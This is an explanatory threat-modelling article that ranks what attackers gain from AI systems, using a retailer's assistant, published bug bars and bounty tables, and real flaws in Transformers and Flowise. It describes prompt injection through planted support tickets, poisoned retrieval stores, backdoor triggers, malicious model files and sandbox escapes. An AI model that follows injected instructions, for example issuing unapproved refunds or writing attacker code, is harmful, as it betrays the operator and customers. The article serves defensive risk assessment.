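# Ranking what attackers gain from AI systems: remote code execution, persistence, data poisoning and output manipulation

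## The four outcomes and what it means to rank them

In threat modelling, computer security defenders list the ways an attacker could harm a system and decide which to deal with first. The list is longer for an AI system, which runs on ordinary servers with ordinary software faults but also contains a model. A model is a program whose behaviour comes largely from data, so an attacker who controls some of that data can change the behaviour. Four outcomes cover much of what an attacker can gain: remote code execution, persistence, data poisoning and output manipulation. Defenders with limited time have to rank these, and the ranking depends a good deal on what they are comparing.

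### One system, four outcomes

An online retailer might run a customer-service assistant built on a large language model, which writes text in reply to the text it receives. The model's weights, a very large set of numbers, store what it learned in training, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model. When a customer writes in, the software searches a retrieval store of returns policies, product manuals and old support tickets, and gives the model the best matches as context. The model can also call a refund tool. This makes the assistant an agent, which is a language model connected to tools it can use to act.

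Remote code execution means that the attacker runs commands or programs of their choosing on a machine they do not own. For the retailer, the main concern is the server behind the assistant. An attacker can get in through a model file, because some file formats let a model carry executable code. *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), a guide from the Japan AI Safety Institute, describes how attackers upload files containing hostile code to public repositories, and the code runs when someone loads the model. An attacker on the server may be able to read customer records, copy the weights and use the refund tool's credentials.

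Persistence means the attacker's influence survives a restart, a new session, a patch or a retraining. Examples include a hostile program that starts whenever the server does and a false document that stays in the retrieval store after the attacker closes the chat.

Data poisoning means corrupting the data a model learns from, or the documents it looks up, so that its behaviour changes. An attacker might slip a fake returns policy into the store. If the retailer also trains the model on old tickets, an attacker might plant tickets that teach it a backdoor, behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses the term only for training data and classes control over the documents a model looks up as a separate attacker capability.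 The wider sense suits a defender better, because planted documents and planted training examples can both affect users until somebody finds and removes them.

Output manipulation means causing the model to give a wrong answer or take a wrong action during use, without changing the model. The two most important techniques are prompt injection and evasion. In prompt injection, an attacker places text where a language model will read it and treat it as instructions. The injection is direct if the attacker types the text into the chat and indirect if the text arrives in an email, a web page or a stored document. In evasion, an attacker alters an input so that a classifier misjudges it. For example, if the retailer screens refund claims with a fraud filter, someone might reword a claim until the filter lets it through.

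### A capability, a duration, a route and an effect

The four outcomes are different kinds of thing. Remote code execution is a capability, persistence is a duration, and data poisoning is a way to gain influence. Output manipulation is an effect, such as the retailer paying out money or a customer getting a bad answer.

One attack can therefore produce all four outcomes. Suppose an attacker files a support ticket that contains instructions to the model, and the retailer's software copies closed tickets into the retrieval store. This is data poisoning, and it is also persistence because the ticket stays in the store through restarts and new chats. When a later customer asks something similar, the model reads the instructions and may issue a refund that nobody approved, which is output manipulation. If the retailer also gives the assistant a shell, a tool that runs commands on the server,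 the same ticket could lead to remote code execution.

*The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks of this sort as a sequence of seven stages, though attackers may skip or merge stages. A kill chain is a model of an attack as a series of steps, any of which a defender might interrupt; NVIDIA has published another for AI applications. The sequence in this paper begins with prompt injection, passes through persistence in the assistant's memory or retrieval store, and ends with the attacker's objective, such as data theft or an unauthorised transaction. The paper covers thirty-six studies and incidents. The number that cross four or more stages is twenty-one in the abstract but fifteen in the introduction. Either count shows that multistage attacks on working products exist, but because the paper selected prominent cases, neither can be used to estimate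 their share of all attacks.

The overlap also appears in the standard catalogues. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, sorts techniques under sixteen attacker aims, including execution, persistence and impact. It gives poisoned training data as an example of what attackers leave behind to persist, and does not list data poisoning as a separate aim.

So a defender who ranks "data poisoning" above "output manipulation" may have compared a method of attack with its result. Worse, the defender may have counted the planted ticket twice, once as poison and once as bad refunds. A ranking therefore has to state which point in the chain it covers. Ranking entry points helps a defender decide what to block, while ranking final effects helps them decide what to limit, such as how much money the assistant can send without a person's approval. For comparing losses, the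 safest unit is the whole chain, from the first planted text to the last improper refund.

### How the Japan AI Safety Institute separates attacks from impacts

Kiribuchi and colleagues deal with the same difficulty by keeping two lists. The first contains eleven attacks, which they name after the technical method. The second contains eleven impacts, which they group by the property they harm: confidentiality (secrets stay secret), integrity (data and behaviour stay correct) or availability (the system keeps working). They then link each attack to the impacts that published research has connected with it. People often use "prompt injection" and "jailbreak" for the same attack. Kiribuchi and colleagues use "prompt injection" because it describes the method, whereas "jailbreak" describes the result, a model whose safeguards have failed.

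The 2025 guide links prompt injection to six impacts, from leaks of internal data to "system compromise", a partial or complete takeover of the system. The severity of prompt injection depends on which of the six follows, so two lists are better than one.

The current version of the mapping, Japan AISI's *Known Attacks and Their Impacts on AI Systems* (2026), has grown to twelve attacks and fifteen impacts, and prompt injection now links to nine. It also has a new entry, "knowledge poisoning", for false material in a retrieval store. The four outcomes fall in different places on this mapping:

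| Outcome | Nearest entry in the 2026 mapping | Links |
|---|---|---|
| Remote code execution | An impact: system compromise | Two attacks lead to it: prompt injection and code injection (hostile code inside a model file) |
| Persistence | None | None |
| Data poisoning | Two attacks: data poisoning and knowledge poisoning | Both lead to model malfunction; data poisoning also leads to leaks of training data and to failed deletion of training samples |
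| Output manipulation | Mainly an impact: model malfunction | Six attacks lead to it, among them both kinds of poisoning, evasion and prompt injection |

The match is approximate. For example, a planted support ticket would count as knowledge poisoning if it contained false facts and as prompt injection if it contained instructions. Japan AISI lists the ability to insert reference data as the requirement for both.

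The institute singles out system compromise as the one impact that opens the way to any other kind of attack, including conventional ones, with damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability. This supports ranking remote code execution high but does not settle the matter, because the mapping contains no estimate of how often attackers achieve it. The empty row also affects the ranking. The mapping has no time axis, so a malfunction that lasts an hour looks the same on it as one that lasts a year. This is partly because the institute assumes that the defender already handles conventional attacks, which include the usual footholds on a server. A threat modeller who works from the mapping has to add duration by hand.

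### Severity, risk and what the attacker would choose

Even with whole chains as the unit, "which is worst?" can mean three things.

Severity is how bad an attack is if it succeeds, and much of the published material on vulnerabilities concerns it. A vendor's bug bar is a table that assigns a severity to each type of vulnerability. CVSS is the 0 to 10 scale for the severity of the software vulnerabilities in CVE, the public catalogue.

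Risk combines severity with the chance that the attack succeeds. NIST's glossary entry *risk* collects definitions from dozens of its publications, and most of them make risk a function of the harm an event would do and the likelihood of the event. One definition equates risk with the relative impact of an exploited vulnerability in the user's environment and leaves out likelihood, so it describes severity. A threat modeller who borrows a "risk" score should therefore check whether it includes a probability.

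Attacker preference is the order in which an attacker would choose attacks, given what each one requires and what the attacker gains from it. Preference affects risk, because another definition in the NIST entry makes likelihood depend on how easy the exploit is and how often attackers currently use it. But preference and risk are separate, because the attacker's gain and the defender's loss can differ widely. For example, if a vandal wrecks a retrieval store, the defender has to pay for repairs, but the vandal receives none of that money.

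Good figures for attackers' costs are scarce. The list of attacker capabilities in Kiribuchi and colleagues is a rough substitute, though it includes no prices. For many prompt injections, the attacker only needs to send input to the model. Code injection requires the attacker to distribute a hostile model file, and Rowhammer, an attack that flips bits in a computer's memory by repeatedly reading neighbouring cells, requires access to the physical memory. Cost per victim also matters. Brodt and colleagues point out that indirect prompt injection has an advantage here, because one poisoned resource can reach every user whose application retrieves it, with no extra effort from the attacker.

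### The expected-loss formula

To compare chains on one scale, a defender can estimate the expected yearly loss from each:

**expected yearly loss = p × (d × t + c)**

The chance that the attack succeeds within a year is p, and d is the loss for each day the attacker has influence. The time to eviction, t, is the number of days between the attacker gaining and losing influence, and c is the cost of cleaning up. The part in brackets is severity in money, and multiplying it by p gives the risk. NIST's definitions do not prescribe multiplication, but the online guide *risk and risk management* describes it as a common convention, with money as the preferred unit for impact.

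The following figures for the retailer are invented. The last column is the attacker's chance of success per attempt times the gain, minus the cost of the attempt.

| Attack | p | d | t | c | Loss if it succeeds | Expected yearly loss | Attacker's expected profit per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running code on the server | 0.01 | $40,000 | 10 | $200,000 | $600,000 | $6,000 | −$15,000 |
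| Planting a false returns policy | 0.10 | $2,000 | 60 | $30,000 | $150,000 | $15,000 | −$300 |
| Talking the assistant into refunds | 0.90 | $500 | 5 | $1,000 | $3,500 | $3,150 | +$55 |

Each ranking has a different attack at the top. Code execution ranks first by severity, by a factor of four. The false policy ranks first by risk because it is ten times as likely to succeed and goes unnoticed for two months. An attacker who wants quick money would choose the refund trick, which costs about $5 to try and brings in $200 three times in ten.

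The attacker's column is the least stable of the three because it depends on who the attacker is. The figure for code execution assumes the attacker spends $20,000 for a 5% chance at $100,000. A group that already owns the tools might spend only $1,000, which would raise its expected profit to $4,000, well above the other two. The column does not cover attackers who want the weights or the customer records for reasons other than money.

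Persistence has no row in the table or symbol in the formula because t and c already account for it, and giving it its own daily loss would count the same damage twice. Each extra day of influence adds p × d to the expected loss, which is $400 for code execution and $200 for the false policy. A foothold that survives the first clean-up also requires a second, more thorough one. A foothold that the attacker never uses costs only the clean-up. If the attacker on the server stays for 40 days instead of 10, and cleaning up costs $400,000 instead of $200,000, the expected yearly loss rises from $6,000 to $20,000 and code execution overtakes the false policy. Better defence can also change the order. If the retailer checked its store often enough to remove the false policy within 10 days, the expected loss from that attack would drop to $5,000, below the original $6,000 for code execution.

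The formula treats the daily loss as constant, but a backdoor may do nothing for months. MITRE's *Poison Training Data*, which defines the technique, says that an input containing the trigger later activates the planted weakness. For such an attack, d has to be the average daily loss over the whole of t. The formula also allows for at most one success a year, because p is a probability. For a refund trick that works afresh every month, the expected number of successes a year should replace p. Some losses continue after the attacker is evicted. If the attacker has copied the model's weights, closing the hole does not recover them, so the defender has to add the value of the stolen model inside the brackets as a lump sum.

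## Starting from the rankings already published

A threat modeller can take a first draft from Microsoft's severity scale for reported flaws, Google's table of the rewards it pays for them, or a set of interviews from 2020 in which researchers asked companies which attacks they fear most. These rankings disagree. For example, Microsoft gives the theft of a confidential model its highest severity, while Google pays at most a quarter as much for it as for the worst category of AI flaw.

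### Microsoft's bug bar for AI

Microsoft publishes a bug bar for AI systems, as it does for its other products. This is a table that its security response team uses to sort incoming reports into four grades. Unlike CVSS and AIVSS, a newer scale for AI systems, it does not produce a numerical score. The ratings below come from the June 2026 version, except for the two poisoning rows, which come from the November 2024 version.

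| Flaw | Condition | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection or evasion | The attacker takes another user's data or performs privileged actions on that user's behalf, with no click | Critical |
| Prompt injection or evasion | The same, but the user has to click at least once | Important |
| Prompt injection or evasion | The attacker only influences the output | None (content-related issue) |
| Poisoning | The model's decisions or content reach other users | Critical |
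| Poisoning | They reach only the attacker | Low |
| Model theft through queries | The weights or architecture are confidential | Critical |
| Model theft through queries | They are public | Low |
| Reconstructing training records | The records are confidential | Important |
| Inferring that a record was in the training data | The records are confidential | Moderate |

Microsoft can rate a prompt injection as high as Critical or give it no rating, depending on its effect. Suppose a planted support ticket makes the retailer's assistant send one customer's address to a stranger. That would be Critical if the customer did nothing to set it off and Important if the customer first had to click a link. If the ticket only made the assistant rude, Microsoft would treat it as a content-related issue and decide whether the report was in scope, without giving it a severity. Unrated issues can still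 be harmful, since the same group includes hate speech, false election information and help with chemical or biological weapons.

When Microsoft introduced the scale, its *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* explained that severity depends on how the product uses the manipulated response. Microsoft assigns a higher severity if other users see the response or if it feeds decisions about them. If only the attacker sees it, Microsoft does not count it as a vulnerability. The company judges poisoning the same way, but the reporter also has to show an effect on the finished model. A backdoor counts only if it survives training and the trigger works when people use the model. At that time Microsoft put poisoning that affects only the attacker out of scope, whereas the 2024 table rates it Low, which in practice is much the same.

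Requiring a click makes the attack less likely to work, but the stolen data is just as sensitive. Microsoft considers ease of exploitation when it grades severity, so its grades already include some of p, the chance of success in the expected-loss formula. A defender who assigns different losses to Critical and Important and then multiplies by p will therefore count the click twice. It is safer to estimate the loss as though no click were needed and let the click lower p.

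Remote code execution does not appear on the AI scale, because Microsoft designed the scale as an addition to its existing categories. Microsoft classes stealing weights from a badly configured storage account as ordinary information disclosure, and editing the stored weights as ordinary tampering. The AI category for model theft covers only working out the weights or architecture by querying the model.

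Microsoft's bug bar for Windows has a rule similar to the advice to rank whole chains. If a flaw can combine with a feature that works as designed to produce a higher class of flaw, Microsoft rates it at the higher class. Its example is elevation of privilege, in which an attacker gains more rights than they should have, leading to remote code execution. If the retailer has given its assistant a shell that works as designed, then by the same reasoning a prompt injection that reaches the shell should get the rating for code execution.

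Persistence has no row either. A backdoor has to survive training to count, but the grades don't otherwise depend on time, much like the Japan AI Safety Institute's mapping.

Microsoft's *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* calls data poisoning the greatest security threat in machine learning, because defenders have no standard ways to detect or mitigate it and many models learn from unchecked public data. Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019), in a supplement to the company's ordinary bug bar, also put data poisoning first in a list of nine threats, but gave no severities. The guidance is compatible with the bug bar because the bug bar mostly measures who gets hurt, while the guidance's reasons concern other factors: poor detection raises t, the time to eviction, and unchecked data raises p.

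### Google's reward table

A bug bounty pays outsiders to report flaws. In October 2025, *How we’re securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025) announced a separate bounty programme for Google's AI products. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* describes three product tiers. "Flagship" covers the AI features in Search, the Gemini apps and the core Workspace applications. "Standard" includes AI Studio and the coding agent Jules, and "other" covers most other AI integrations.

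Google pays the most for what it calls rogue actions, which are attacks that change a victim's account or data. Context manipulation means lasting interference with a victim's AI environment, so it is a form of persistence. The caps for context manipulation and model theft come from *Google Launches Dedicated AI Bug Bounty With Rewards Up to $30,000*, published by the news aggregator Particle.news. The table compares the AI rewards with those Google listed for ordinary flaws in its web services as of February 2025. A dash means neither outlet gives a figure for that tier.

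| Programme | Flaw | Top tier | Second tier | Third tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Remote code execution on a Google server | $101,010 | $101,010 | $75,000 |
| Ordinary | Unrestricted access to files or a database | $75,000 | $75,000 | $50,000 |
| Ordinary | Logic flaw exposing sensitive personal data | $50,000 | $50,000 | $31,337 |
| AI | Rogue actions | $20,000 | $15,000 | – |
| AI | Theft of sensitive data | $15,000 | $15,000 | $10,000 |
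| AI | Context manipulation | $5,000 | – | – |
| AI | Model theft | $5,000 | – | – |

At the top tier, a report of code execution earns five times as much as one of a rogue action and twenty times as much as one of context manipulation. Bonuses don't change the first ratio. An exceptional report of code execution can earn $151,515, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward* puts the maximum for a single AI report at $30,000.

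The tiers of the two programmes do not match exactly. Google sorts ordinary web services by what a compromise would expose, and it adds two lower tiers, omitted from the table above, for companies it has acquired. Code execution earns $10,000 in the more sensitive of these acquisitions and between $1,337 and $5,000 in the rest. The reward for the same outcome can therefore fall by more than nine-tenths when the asset is less important. Code execution on a minor acquisition's server earns less than a rogue action in Gemini, so Google's table does not support the rule that code execution always comes first.

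The data-theft rows are the closest match between the programmes, since both cover leaks of a user's sensitive data. Google pays up to $50,000 for a leak caused by an ordinary logic flaw and up to $15,000 for one caused by a flaw in an AI feature. The victim's loss could be the same in both cases, so the reward is not a direct measure of harm. Perhaps Google pays less for AI flaws because it expects them to be easier to find or harder to exploit reliably.

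Google's phone programme gives the clearest price for persistence. Help Net Security's *Google to pay up to $1.5 million for zero-click Pixel Titan M* (2026) reports a top reward of $1.5 million for a persistent attack that takes over a Pixel phone, including its security chip, without any action by the owner. The same attack without persistence earns up to $750,000. HotHardware's *Google Raises Top Android Bug Bounty to $1.5 Million* gives the previous amounts as $1 million and $500,000, so persistence doubled the maximum reward then too.

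This fits the expected-loss formula, in which time multiplies the daily loss. Persistence adds $750,000 to the price of a complete phone takeover, while lasting interference with an AI assistant's context is worth at most $5,000, so the value of lasting access depends on what the attacker can do with it. The factor of two should not be used directly in a model, though, because persistence on a phone is also hard to achieve, and part of the extra money may be for that difficulty.

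Like Microsoft, Google leaves bad content out of its ranking. SecurityWeek reports that the programme excludes prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues but covers attacks that modify a victim's account or leak sensitive data. A prompt injection should therefore qualify if it causes a rogue action, but would earn nothing if it only produces an offensive reply. Google says a reward programme is the wrong format for content problems and asks people to report them inside the product, where the report can include the model and the context.

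### What the price of a bug measures

Google's ordinary rules base rewards on a flaw's maximum impact, but they also include deductions that have little to do with impact. Google pays less if the attack needs significant action by the victim, if the attacker must already have access to something of the victim's, or if the flaw is unexploitable in practice. In one example from the rules, an attacker can exploit the flaw only after a million web requests. The deduction lowers the reward from $500 to $200, and a bonus for an excellent report raises it to $300. The rewards therefore reflect both severity and likelihood, as Microsoft's grades do.

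They also depend on how many reports Google wants. In May 2026 the company ended its bonuses for remote code execution in Chrome's renderer, the part of the browser that processes web pages. SecurityWeek links this to a surge in AI-driven submissions and cites researchers who found that some Chrome rewards had fallen to a tenth of their previous size. Google said it was prioritizing the categories with the highest risk to users and those that are still hard to find with automated tools. Google has less reason to pay a person to find a type of flaw that a program can find easily, however much damage the flaw could do.

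The clearest case came on 1 October 2026, when Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities through its bounty for open-source software. Help Net Security's *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (2026) quotes the company's reason, a rise in automated submissions of which "the vast majority" were invalid. The programme's payment for a flaw in one of those projects dropped to zero, although the flaw was as dangerous as it had been the day before. The pressure is general, with Google's *Expanding Transparency* citing fifteen times as many duplicate reports as in 2023.

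The maximum rewards are also a poor guide to ordinary payments. Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review* describes an invitation-only event in Tokyo for finding AI flaws, which produced more than 70 reports and more than $400,000 in rewards, or about $5,700 a report. The AI programme is still small. TechRadar's *Google paid over $17 million to bug hunters in 2025* reports that the programme paid $350,000 of the $17.1 million, about 2%, though it only opened in October of that year.

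A sceptic might object that none of this shows what an attacker would pay, because Google and an attacker are buying different things. Google wants a report so that it can repair the flaw, and it pays only the first person to send one. It generally refuses reports that come through brokers, who trade in undisclosed flaws. It also doesn't try to control what finders publish after a repair, a policy that Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* sums up as "we buy bugs, not silence". An attacker needs the flaw to stay secret, because it loses most of its value once the vendor fixes it. The attacker's price should therefore depend on how long the secret will last and what the target is worth, neither of which determines the bounty.

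The bounty sets a minimum criminal price only for a finder who would sell to either side, since that person has no reason to accept less from a criminal than Google would pay. But many finders would never sell to a criminal, and attackers can look for flaws themselves. Many prompt injections may not need to be bought at all. The minimum can also be far below what a flaw is worth to an attacker. In the case of model theft, a competitor might value the weights of a leading commercial model at vastly more than $5,000.

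The objection is right about the amounts and mostly right about the order. A defender should not use bounties to estimate an attacker's expected profit. Bounties are more informative when a vendor sets them for attacks that differ in only one feature, as Google did with persistence on the Pixel. Even then, the difference between the bounties only shows how much more Google would pay to learn of the flaw.

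### What 28 organisations feared in 2020

Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), all at Microsoft, asked defenders instead. For *Adversarial Machine Learning - Industry Perspectives*, they interviewed a developer who built models and the person responsible for security at each of 28 organisations, though in some organisations these were the same person. They went through a list of eleven attacks and asked respondents to choose the one that would hurt their organisation most.

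Poisoning received 10 votes and model stealing 6. Backdoored models and model inversion, which recovers private features of the training data, each received 4. Membership inference, which reveals whether a particular record was in the training data, received 3. Adversarial examples, the research term for the altered inputs used in evasion, received 2. Nobody chose the other five options, which included attacks on software dependencies and the machine-learning supply chain.

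These votes add up to 29, although the paper describes 28 organisations with one vote each. The breakdown by sector also adds up to 29, so the researchers may have counted one organisation twice. One vote would not change the top of the ranking, but with so few respondents the gaps between lower-ranked items mean little.

The ranking depends heavily on which options were listed. The closest option to ordinary code execution was software dependencies, which are only one way of achieving it. The list left out persistence and prompt injection. But when one security analyst described the organisation's actual priorities, they said, "Our top threat vector is spearphishing and malware on the box." Spearphishing is sending a deceptive message tailored to a particular person, and malware on the box is a hostile program running on the organisation's own machine. The analyst was describing remote code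 execution and a common way of getting it, and thought attacks on models looked "futuristic".

The votes also came from people new to the subject. Only 5 of the 28 organisations said they had a working knowledge of attacks on machine learning, and only 6 were ready to assign staff to the problem. Kumar and colleagues suggest that poisoning did well partly because of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users provoked into posting abuse in 2016. A financial technology company mentioned Tay when explaining its fear of inappropriate recommendations. The votes for poisoning may therefore reflect how easily people could imagine such an attack rather than how likely it is.

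The sample was also atypical. Ten of the organisations worked in cybersecurity, none were startups, and most were based in the United States or Europe. Few had physical products such as cars or drones, and the researchers suggest this is one reason nobody chose adversarial examples in the physical world.

The survey is good evidence of what security-minded companies worried about in 2020, but it is weak evidence on severity and contains almost nothing on how code execution compares with the rest.

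### Where the lists conflict

The sources disagree most sharply about weight theft, which several of the four outcomes can cause, though it is not one of the four itself.

| Outcome or loss | Microsoft | Google | Votes in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote code execution | Outside the AI scale | Up to $101,010 | 0 for software dependencies, the nearest option |
| Persistence | No rating | Up to $5,000 for context manipulation; doubles the top phone reward | Not an option |
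| Data poisoning | Critical if it reaches other users | No separate category in SecurityWeek's account | 10 |
| Output manipulation | Critical, Important or unrated | Up to $20,000 for rogue actions; nothing for content alone | 2 for adversarial examples |
| Theft of weights | Critical if confidential | Up to $5,000 | 6 |

The two companies have not always defined model theft the same way. Microsoft includes using a model's answers to build a copy that works equally well. Google's (2023) criteria for its earlier AI rewards excluded any attack that did not recover the exact architecture and weights. If Google still applies that test, it is offering a modest reward for a harder attack.

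Concern for other users explains much of Microsoft's scale, but not its rating for model theft, which depends on how confidential the model is. When an attacker copies a confidential model, the loss falls mainly on the company that trained it. Google's ordinary programme mainly protects the confidentiality and integrity of user data. If its AI programme has the same priority, that would help explain why Google pays less for a flaw that lets attackers steal its own property than for one that lets them steal a customer's email. A company that rents its model from a supplier has no weights to lose and can ignore this row, but one whose business is the model should probably follow Microsoft.

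The gap for data poisoning in Google's column may have a practical cause. Google tells researchers to target only their own accounts and not to compromise others' data. Poisoning a shared training set would be hard to demonstrate under those rules. A missing bounty category can therefore mean that outsiders have no safe way to test for the flaw, and defenders should not read it as a sign of low severity.

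For planted documents, a closer guide is the example severity scale offered by HackerOne, which runs bounty programmes for other firms. The scale lists an attack as Critical if it changes a retrieval store so that every user sees malicious or misleading content. Google's $5,000 cap for context manipulation looks much lower, but SecurityWeek describes that category in terms of a single victim's environment. Much of the difference could be due to the number of people who read the poisoned material.

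The retailer's three attacks show how much the published scales need adjusting. Code execution on the server is easy to rank because Google pays the most for it and Microsoft's Windows rule puts it in a higher class than elevation of privilege. The false returns policy is harder to rank. Under HackerOne's example, it would be Critical if every customer saw it. Microsoft defines data poisoning as a change to training data, which excludes a false document in a retrieval store. If the document contained no instructions and only made the assistant give wrong answers, it might be classed as a content-related issue with no severity.

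The refund trick fits neither vendor's scale. The attacker uses their own account and takes money from the retailer, so no other user's data leaks or account changes. Microsoft and Google wrote their tables for platforms with very many users, and the typical victim in them is another user. A retailer that copied either table unchanged could leave out the attack most likely to succeed under the invented figures.

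The fix is to replace "another user" with "anyone other than the attacker", which includes the company itself. The refund trick then gets a severity rating, the lowest of the three. The false policy ranks between the refund trick and code execution, whether or not the policy contains instructions.

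## Judging remote code execution

Threat modellers usually rank remote code execution first because it can produce the other three outcomes. On an ordinary server, a program has the permissions of the account that started it, so an attacker who runs code under that account can read or change whatever the account can. The attacker may be able to read passwords, customer records and the model's weights. The attacker may also be able to poison data by editing the retrieval store, get the same effect as output manipulation by rewriting replies on their way to customers, and gain persistence by adding a program that starts with the server.

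Pluto Security's *One Line. Zero Warnings. Full Compromise*, an account of a flaw in a popular library for running models, lists similar gains, including stolen keys, a foothold that survives reboots, corrupted build systems and copies of datasets and weights. Microsoft's bug bar for Windows is consistent with this view. Microsoft rates a flaw Critical if it lets an anonymous outsider run code on a server, and Important if the attacker has to log in first. It never rates tampering with a server's stored data above Important, even if the change outlasts a restart.

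Code execution is at least as severe as a second attack if the code can do everything the second attack does, for at least as long. But an attacker who loses access to the server after an hour may do less damage than one who plants a false returns policy that stays up for two months. And if the server can't write to the machine that holds the retrieval store, running code on the server doesn't let the attacker poison the store. So this comparison has to be made separately for each place where code might run.

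### Where the code runs

In most AI systems, an attacker could run code in one or more of four places. A sandbox is a closed-off environment that limits what a program can access, and some products use one to run code for their users. An application server runs the software around a model and often sends its requests to a model that another company hosts. An inference server holds the model's weights and produces the replies. A training cluster is the group of machines a company uses to train the model.

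| Where the code runs | Usually within reach | Out of reach unless the attacker gets further |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox for users' code | Files from the current session, and any secrets the operator passes in | Other users' data, the host machine, the internal network |
| Application server calling a hosted model | Service keys, customer records, instructions to the model, replies | The provider's weights and training data |
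| Inference server | Weights, users' messages, replies, the server's own credentials | Training data, and often the customer database |
| Training cluster | Training data, unfinished weights, training code, storage credentials | Live conversations, and replies until someone deploys the new model |

The sandbox is the clearest exception to the rule that code execution ranks first. In April 2025 Microsoft gave its Copilot assistant a sandbox for running Python, a feature meant to let users run code on a machine they did not own. Bernard (2025), in *How we Rooted Copilot*, became root, the account with full control of a Linux system, and described the gain as "Absolutely nothing!" The sandbox allowed no outgoing traffic and contained no useful files, and every known way of breaking out had been patched. Microsoft rated the flaw Moderate, which was too low for a bounty. Its Windows bug bar rates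 code execution by a logged-in user one grade higher, although Microsoft grades online services on a separate scale.

The result depended on the sandbox staying secure. Rubrik Zero Labs, a security research group, has since reported a flaw that let an attacker escape Copilot's sandbox to the host machine and from there reach the victim's Microsoft 365 data. The flaw scored 8.8 on CVSS.

An attacker who can run code inside a container, a type of isolated environment, may not need to break out of it. Praetorian's *Beyond Prompt Injection* describes a test of a platform that trains and hosts customers' models. The security firm's testers opened a free trial account and deployed a model that ran their code. From the model's container, they could reach the provider's internal services and databases. Praetorian sells such tests and does not name the platform, so outsiders cannot check its claims,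 but the mechanism is ordinary. The platform was supposed to let customers run code, and the harm came from the container's network connection.

Secrets can also end up inside the sandbox. According to Debian's *CVE-2026-70471*, Flowise, a tool for building applications around language models, gave its sandbox all the variables in a user's workspace, even if that user had no permission to see them. These included values from the server's own settings. Eventus Security's *Flowise Vulnerability Exposes Host RCE Capabilities* describes another flaw, in which Flowise silently ran code in a local container if an operator had not set up the intended cloud sandbox.

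An attacker who can run code on an application server can usually achieve all four outcomes, but cannot copy or alter model weights that a provider stores elsewhere. The attacker can still steal the key the server uses to call the model, then make requests at the owner's expense. If the key also allows fine-tuning (further training of an existing model), the attacker might train an altered version and direct the application to it. A reviewer therefore needs to know both whether the key was exposed and what it permits.

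An inference server has to load the weights to run the model, so an attacker who can run code on it can often copy them, which matters if they are confidential. Large models take a long time to copy, so limiting outgoing traffic offers some protection. Editing the weights on this server changes the model's replies, but only until the operator reloads a clean copy. The training data is normally stored elsewhere.

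An attacker on a training cluster may gain less at first, because the cluster does not usually serve customers. But the attacker can plant a backdoor in a model that the company later copies to all its inference servers. The backdoor stays in those copies even after the company removes the attacker from the cluster, so the time to eviction in the expected-loss formula has to run until the company withdraws the last affected model.

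### Loading a model file

Hugging Face hosts more than a million models and publishes Transformers, an open-source library for running them. The library's `trust_remote_code` setting controls whether it may run code supplied with a model. The setting is off by default, and many organisations treat a model as safe to load as long as the setting stays off.

CVE-2026-4372 disproved that assumption. According to the US National Vulnerability Database's entry, *CVE-2026-4372 Detail*, a hostile configuration file could make Transformers download and run an attacker's code with the victim's full permissions, even with the setting off. The victim only had to load the model in the normal way and saw no warning. Hugging Face fixed the flaw in version 5.3.0, released on 4 March 2026.

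The sources disagree about who was exposed. NVD lists every version before 5.3.0. Pluto Security says only versions 4.56.0 to 5.2.x were affected, and only on machines that also had the optional kernels package. Pluto's range is more convincing because the company traced the faulty code to the release that introduced it.

Pluto counts about 232 million downloads of the vulnerable versions during the six months before the fix. The kernels package had about 1.7 million in the same period, less than 1% as many. Downloads are a poor count of machines, since one download can end up on many of them, but the larger figure probably overstates the exposure by a wide margin. Pluto replies that the kernels requirement concentrated the risk, because the package is common on machines with the graphics processors that run large models. Those machines may also have been more likely to hold cloud credentials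 and valuable weights.

The severity label is also inconsistent. GitLab's *CVE-2026-4372* (2026) repeats the description of the flaw as "critical" but gives it a CVSS score of 7.8, which is High. The score is based on a local attack that requires a user to take part. This is reasonable for an engineer who chooses a model and loads it by hand, but some companies have automated systems that load and test new models without anyone watching. In those systems, the attacker needs less help than the score implies.

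The exposure continued after the fix was released. NVD published its entry on 24 May, 81 days after the fixed version came out. Pluto found that vulnerable versions still made up about 23% of weekly downloads nearly three months after the fix. A defender's chance of being attacked depends on the version each machine runs, which can differ between an engineer's laptop and the production servers.

Zero Day Initiative's *(0Day) Hugging Face Transformers Transformer-XL Model Deserialization of Untrusted Data* (2025) describes another such flaw, in which Transformers could run an attacker's code when a user opened a malicious model file. Attackers have also used Hugging Face without exploiting any flaw in the library. Pluto cites a malicious repository, discovered by the security company HiddenLayer, that was downloaded about 244,000 times in under 18 hours. Victims had to start the malicious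 program themselves, so there were presumably fewer infections than downloads.

SiliconANGLE's *Critical Hugging Face Transformers flaw ran attacker code* (2026) reports that Pluto advises treating loading a model as running code. A company that follows this advice would first open an unfamiliar model in a sandbox with no credentials and no network access. If the model were hostile, the attacker would gain about as much as Bernard did.

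### Running what a model writes

Some software has a model write a program and then runs it. Flowise did this in its CSV Agent, which worked on tables of data. A filter checked the program against a list of forbidden patterns, and if none matched, Flowise ran the program outside any sandbox.

According to NVD's *CVE-2026-70477 Detail* (2026), an attacker could use prompt injection to make the model write a malicious program that passed the filter and ran with the permissions of the account running Flowise. Zero Day Initiative, which buys and coordinates reports of software flaws, confirms in *Flowise CSV Agent Prompt Injection Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026) that the attacker did not need to log in. One of the initiative's researchers found the flaw.

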